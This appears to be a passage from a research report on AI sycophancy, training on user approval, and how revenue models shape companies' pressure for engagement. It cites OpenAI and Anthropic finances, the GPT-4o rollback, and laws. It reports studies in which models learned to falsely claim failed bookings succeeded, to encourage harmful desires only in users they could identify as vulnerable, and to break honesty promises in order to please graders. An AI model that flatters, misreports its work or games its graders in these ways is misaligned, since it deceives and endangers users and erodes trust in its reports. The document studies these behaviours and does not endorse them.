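People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments on style and live conversation, they also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that compared two versions of a model by users' ratings or their wish to return would therefore tend to choose the more flattering one, even if nobody there wanted a flattering model. Users would be unlikely to object, since someone who wrongly believes they behaved well has no reason to complain about an AI that agrees.

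Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence that companies have an incentive to flatter users is stronger than their evidence of its size, because people reported only an intention to return after one encounter. In the four-week trial described earlier, relationship-seeking models lost much of their initial appeal. Someone who loses a friend after following flattering advice might stop using the chatbot, or might never connect the loss to the advice. Companies can also have reasons to limit flattery, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025.

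### What a model can learn from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far training on approval can go. Because letting a model harm real people would be unethical, they had other language models play the users and rate the replies. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on its best- and worst-rated conversations.

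In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported it. The model already had safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users.

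Most people would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, since encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. This harm is hard to find by sampling because a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to see only about two examples. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

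Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the drug-taking and similar conversations. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about success and instead talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

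The simulation shows that a model trained for approval will learn to exploit users who reward such behaviour, if they exist and the model can identify them. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have plenty of clues about who they are. The simulation cannot show how common such behaviour is in products, because the researchers designed users who would reward it.

Sycophancy may be hard to filter out of training data even when nobody rewards it deliberately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Sycophancy grew with the number of pairs, even though the data were neutral. Removing more than 70% of one large dataset did not change the level of sycophancy, so it apparently did not come from a small set of flattering examples that could be deleted.

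### Does a stronger model flatter less?

A more capable model could earn the same approval by being more useful. In the invented example above, users liked only 30% of corrections. If a stronger model explained their mistakes so well that they liked more than 50%, correcting them would earn more likes than agreeing. But a stronger model might also be better at flattering users or guessing what they want to hear. Which improves faster, usefulness or flattery, probably depends on whether users can check the result, as they usually can with a program but not with advice about leaving a partner.

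Studies disagree on whether larger models are more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Several recent comparisons suggest the opposite. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. When they did abandon one, they tended to become more confident, so their rarer errors might be more convincing. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which tested a handful of small models that score pictures of fantasy characters, sycophancy fell steeply as model size increased. *SyPS* (2026) found that the largest model it tested was the least sensitive to social cues, but that models of similar size differed widely, so training probably matters too.

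Other comparisons favour the weaker model, but with qualifications. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure 18% of the time and GPT-4.1 13%, but GPT-4.1 already accepted so many statements as true that pressure had little room to change its answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models wrong hints on hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 followed 8% of the hints and the much older GPT-3.5 followed none, perhaps because a model has to be fairly capable to construct an argument that leads to the wrong number. But on easier questions, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time. GPT-5.1 also solved 76% of the hard problems and GPT-3.5 only 43%, so GPT-5.1's users would still have received far fewer wrong answers.

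These studies compare finished models, which companies trained in different ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of capability. Giving models of different sizes the same training is more informative. Warmth training raised errors in all five of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's models, including the largest. Williams and colleagues found that training on simulated feedback also made Google's Gemma-2 models behave harmfully, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Greater size did not prevent these effects in either study, though today's leading models are far more capable than any of the models tested.

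A stronger reward model can make the training more effective. In Irvine and colleagues' tests, each tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in its training data added about 11. A company with many users may therefore gain more by training the reward model on more records of their behaviour than by making it larger.

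Reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models more capable, can also teach them to please whatever grades their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewarded, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

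The grader in that run was an automated process, not a user, and a model scores well on code tests mostly by writing code that works. To test whether more capable models become more useful or more flattering when users are the graders, researchers could train a weak and a strong model on people's ratings of replies to questions with known answers. Half of the raters would learn whether each reply was right before rating it. If the strong model became more accurate only when trained on the informed raters' scores, it would be using its ability to improve whatever users could check. If it became more accurate with both groups, better explanations alone might be enough to lead users to rate honest answers higher.

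## Whether more capable AI changes the commercial pressure for engagement

Training on users' approval can make a model more flattering. How far companies take this depends partly on the commercial pressure for engagement, which is the extra profit they make when people come back more often or stay longer. People who expect AI to keep improving disagree about what will happen to that pressure.

### Three positions

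One position is that more capable AI eases the commercial pressure for engagement. A customer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug wants it fixed and gains nothing from chatting about it. An agent that finishes in ten minutes is worth more than one that takes an hour, so its maker can charge more or win the contract. Flattery helps little, because a business can test the code, compare results and switch suppliers. As models take on more work that people will pay for, income from that work outgrows income from attention, so a company loses little revenue when a lonely user spends less time with its AI.

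The opposite position is that greater capability raises the commercial pressure for engagement. If several companies sell models that all write good letters, customers can't choose between them on letter quality, so they choose the personality they like or the product they are used to. Advanced models are expensive to build and run, and most consumers pay nothing. A company has to recover the cost of free users by showing them ads or turning them into subscribers, and both require them to keep coming back. A more capable model can also bring them back more effectively, since it can retain more information about each user and better predict what that user likes to hear.

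On another view, whether a company seeks engagement depends on how it makes money, and more capable AI only amplifies the existing incentive. A company that sells attention will use better AI to hold more of it, while one that charges for completed tasks will use it to complete more tasks. If so, two companies with equally capable AI but different sources of income would treat their users differently, and a company that changed how it charged would also change its behaviour, even if its AI stayed the same.

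### What another conversation is worth

A simple calculation shows where these positions diverge. Suppose a subscriber pays a fixed fee *F* each month, makes *m* requests that each cost the company *c* to answer, and renews each month with probability *r*. On average the subscriber pays for 1/(1 − r) months, so the company's expected profit is:

profit = (F − c·m) / (1 − r)

The table uses invented figures, with a fee of $20 and a cost of 5 cents per request.

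| Subscriber | Requests per month | Chance of renewing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90% | $150 |
| Chats longer, no more likely to renew | 150 | 90% | $125 |
| Chats longer and grows attached | 150 | 95% | $250 |
| Gets the job done in fewer requests | 50 | 95% | $350 |

A company that charges a flat fee loses money when users chat for the sake of chatting and makes money when they renew. The most profitable subscriber in the table gets help quickly and stays, which supports the view that capability eases the pressure for engagement. But the figure in the last row holds only if usefulness raises renewals as much as attachment does. If usefulness raised them only to 92%, the expected profit would be about $219, and attachment would be more profitable.

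Advertising changes the result because the company earns money from each request. If a better model answers a question in half as many messages, the company has half as many chances to show an ad, unless the person asks new questions.

Usage fees have a similar effect, although the customers are mostly businesses. They usually pay for the amount of computation an agent uses, so an agent that does the same job with half the computation earns its maker half the fee. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched the larger GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex programming at about a fifth of the cost per task. If customers' bills fell by the same proportion, OpenAI would need five times as much work from them to earn the same revenue. Customers today are therefore only partly paying for finished work. They pay for computation, and rely on competition between AI companies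 to make it worth the price.

### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

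Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

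ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so a company can end up with a model that flatters people without relying on ads. OpenAI was trying to please users, and did not say it was trying to increase revenue. It could measure whether users were pleased better than whether the model was good for them. Its quick reversal also shows that flattery can become a commercial problem once it is obvious. A milder version might have stayed, since the users who tested the released one had not objected.

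In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a more capable model. Users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back, according to Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. This is evidence that customers don't simply follow capability, but not that they wanted the flattering April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn three months earlier. They may have missed a warmer manner, or habits and prompts that had worked well with the old model.

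OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying users could choose it by then, so the share among people who had the option was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. Still, a company can apparently disappoint a small, strongly attached group without much commercial harm once most of its customers have moved to something better.

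### Time spent and return visits

In August 2025, three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said its goal was not to hold people's attention and that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful, and that people who found it helpful would subscribe "for the long haul".

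The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to increase how much people interacted with it. The newspaper reported that users in tests were more likely to return daily to the flattering GPT-4o update. It also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff about intense competition and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

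These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI had disclaimed time spent as a goal, but not return visits, and a target for daily users is a target for return visits. The claim that returning shows usefulness is the weak point. A student may come back every day because ChatGPT explains chemistry well, and someone else may do so because it agrees that all their friends are jealous of them. Each counts as one daily user. OpenAI could tell these cases apart by checking whether people got what they came for, and it said in the same post that it was working on measuring usefulness over the long term.

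The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but because reporters looked for them, they don't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened with a less agreeable model.

### Where the money comes from

By late 2026, business customers provided a large share of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI breaks down its revenue by type of customer, while Anthropic does so by method of payment.

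| Company and period | Revenue | Main split | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | About half from businesses and half from consumers | Roughly 2% to 3%, estimated from the pace in August |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 80% from usage fees and 20% from subscriptions | None listed |

OpenAI's figures come from remarks by its finance chief and from press reports. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20%, according to 孙. We calculate from this that businesses' share of revenue rose by about 13 percentage points in three months, from about 37% in the second quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the revenue growth to demand for newer models and business products. We would expect this if greater capability moves a company towards selling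 the work its models do.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentions aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents in the same months. Consumer revenue grew too, from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so greater capability may have made users' attention a smaller part of OpenAI's business without making that attention less valuable.

Anthropic's revenue mix hardly changed while its models improved. Usage fees made up 83% of its revenue in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis by the Chinese technology magazine 极客公园 of Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. The other 20% includes business subscriptions, so individuals account for less than that. Anthropic did not tell investors how many daily or monthly users it has. By its main measure of customer retention,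 which excludes individual subscribers, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Business customers can spend heavily. In the third quarter, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A company with this kind of revenue has little financial reason to prolong people's chats.

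Selling to businesses weakens the pressure for engagement but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still has a reason to build habits of use. It records the computing cost of free users as a sales and marketing expense. According to 极客公园, it told investors that free access was largely meant to build awareness and habits, and that developers who first used Claude on their own had then persuaded their employers to buy it. It also warned that rivals with stronger consumer products could win those people first.

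Anthropic also said that demand exceeded its computing power. During such a shortage, every long chat on a flat-fee plan uses capacity that the company could sell to a business. Cheaper computing would remove this reason not to encourage long chats, so a company that seems uninterested in holding users' attention may become more interested when the shortage ends.

#### Free users and the cost of serving them

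According to 孙, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, so OpenAI has to cover the cost of serving the rest. The company's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, even as revenue rose by almost half. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a projection of $115 billion in capital spending by 2029.

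By these figures, one OpenAI subscriber brings in roughly as much revenue as 70 free users who see ads. Excluding advertising, OpenAI's consumer business brings in about $190 a year for each of its roughly 100 million subscribers. If ads bring in $3 billion a year, the fastest pace reported so far, that is about $2.70 for each of the 1.1 billion free users. OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users in the third quarter. At $190 each, they would add more than $4 billion a year, though many may have chosen cheaper plans.

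For now, OpenAI gains more by turning free users into subscribers than by showing them more ads, so return visits and renewals matter more to it than the length of each chat. The first two positions disagree about whether people subscribe because the model is useful or because they have grown fond of it, and revenue figures can't show which reason is right.

ChatGPT use has also moved in a different direction from revenue. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that about 73% of messages in July 2025 were probably unrelated to work, up from about half in June 2024. Work messages more than tripled in that time, but other messages grew about eightfold. Better models brought in more work and even more personal conversation. A company can therefore earn most of its new revenue from programmers while most of its conversations are with people who want advice, and over-reliance in those conversations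 is hard to notice.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its annualized advertising revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August, according to Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it reached $2 billion before the November shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure projects an unusually busy period over a full year. It would be about 6% of the $50 billion in total annualized revenue that 杨 (2026) reports for OpenAI in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

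According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, on other information from their use of ChatGPT. OpenAI labels the ads and keeps them separate from answers. It says that advertising does not influence the answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

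In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, which gives OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations than payment by the minute would. It may earn more from two messages about running shoes than from an hour of conversation about a breakup. OpenAI gains most when people use ChatGPT to decide what to buy and act on what they find there.

Advertising could affect over-reliance even if advertisers never change the AI's answers, because a careful user who compares three shops before buying is less certain to buy from the advertiser. OpenAI says that its measures of trust and relevance have stayed strong as advertising has spread, but it has not published them, and stated trust would be a poor guide to over-reliance. A useful test would show ads to a random half of users and record whether the other half checked recommendations more often before buying.

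Anthropic has taken the opposite position, saying in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give it an incentive to increase how long people used Claude and how often they returned, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It said it might reconsider, and promised to explain its reasons if it did. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* likewise describes Anthropic as building software for businesses rather than an advertising network.

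The promise cost Anthropic little, since it had far fewer consumers to show ads to. Keeping the promise under pressure from new shareholders would be more informative. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That gives its directors legal protection if they turn down advertising revenue, but does not oblige them to do so.

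### Companion apps

The argument that greater capability eases the pressure for engagement hardly applies to companion apps. A user who asks an AI friend about its day has no task for it to finish, so a better model can't increase revenue by finishing sooner and can only be better company.

In the tests described earlier, Chai Research and Meta trained for engagement and mostly succeeded, although neither company varied capability alone. Even if relationship-seeking models lose some of their appeal over time, making them more capable seems unlikely to give companies like these less reason to seek engagement.

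### Why the evidence can't settle the question

The strongest evidence that a company's revenue model determines its commercial pressure for engagement comes from comparing OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are of similar quality. OpenAI, which has a billion free users, sells ads and sets targets for daily use. Anthropic, which earns its money from usage fees, is not publicly known to do either. But these are only two companies, and they also differ in their founders, customers and legal structure. Anthropic's attitude to engagement may have led it to choose business customers, rather than the choice of customers shaping its attitude.

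A company's revenue model also doesn't explain flattery very well. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in 11 models whose makers have quite different businesses. A company that depends on usage fees may still train its models on people's ratings.

Capability and revenue have changed together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of capability by following a single company over time. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model, extended its advertising to more countries and won more business customers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change affected its incentive to keep users engaged. There is also little evidence on whether personalisation in better models makes people use them more habitually. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

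Companies could answer this question with the kind of test they already run. A company could give some subscribers a stronger model and others a weaker one, with a warm and a plain version of each. If warmth raised renewals by 4 percentage points with the weaker model but only 1 point with the stronger one, capability would have reduced what the company gains from warmth. If warmth instead added 6 points with the stronger model, capability would have increased that gain. No company has made its internal experiments fully public, and OpenAI did not release the results of the user tests behind the GPT-4o update even when it explained what had gone wrong.

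### What the companies tell their models about dependence

Both companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to flatter users and, since late 2025, to support people's relationships with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user asks about a personal decision, such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer.

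Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just provide it unless the person has said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to.

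Anthropic's test is the more useful of the two for over-reliance because it distinguishes handing over a chore from giving up a skill. It is also harder to apply, because a model rarely has enough information to predict what a user would endorse on reflection, and a user who is pleased with a wrong answer would endorse it until they discovered the error.

Guidelines of this kind constrain the model's behavior more than the company's decisions. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but the release went ahead because OpenAI had no test for it. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems with a model's personality or reliability, even when user tests look good. Neither set of guidelines limits the usage targets managers can set.

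### Laws on engagement and human-like AI

Governments have started to regulate human-like AI, mostly by requiring disclosure and protecting children. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, was due to start in August 2026. The bans would probably not cover an assistant that is merely agreeable and habit-forming.

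China has gone furthest towards regulating engagement. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited providers from having design goals of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence. It also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A rule about design goals is hard to enforce because a company can produce dependence while aiming only to satisfy customers, as the GPT-4o update nearly did.

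California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, and it is less clear how far it covers general assistants. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.
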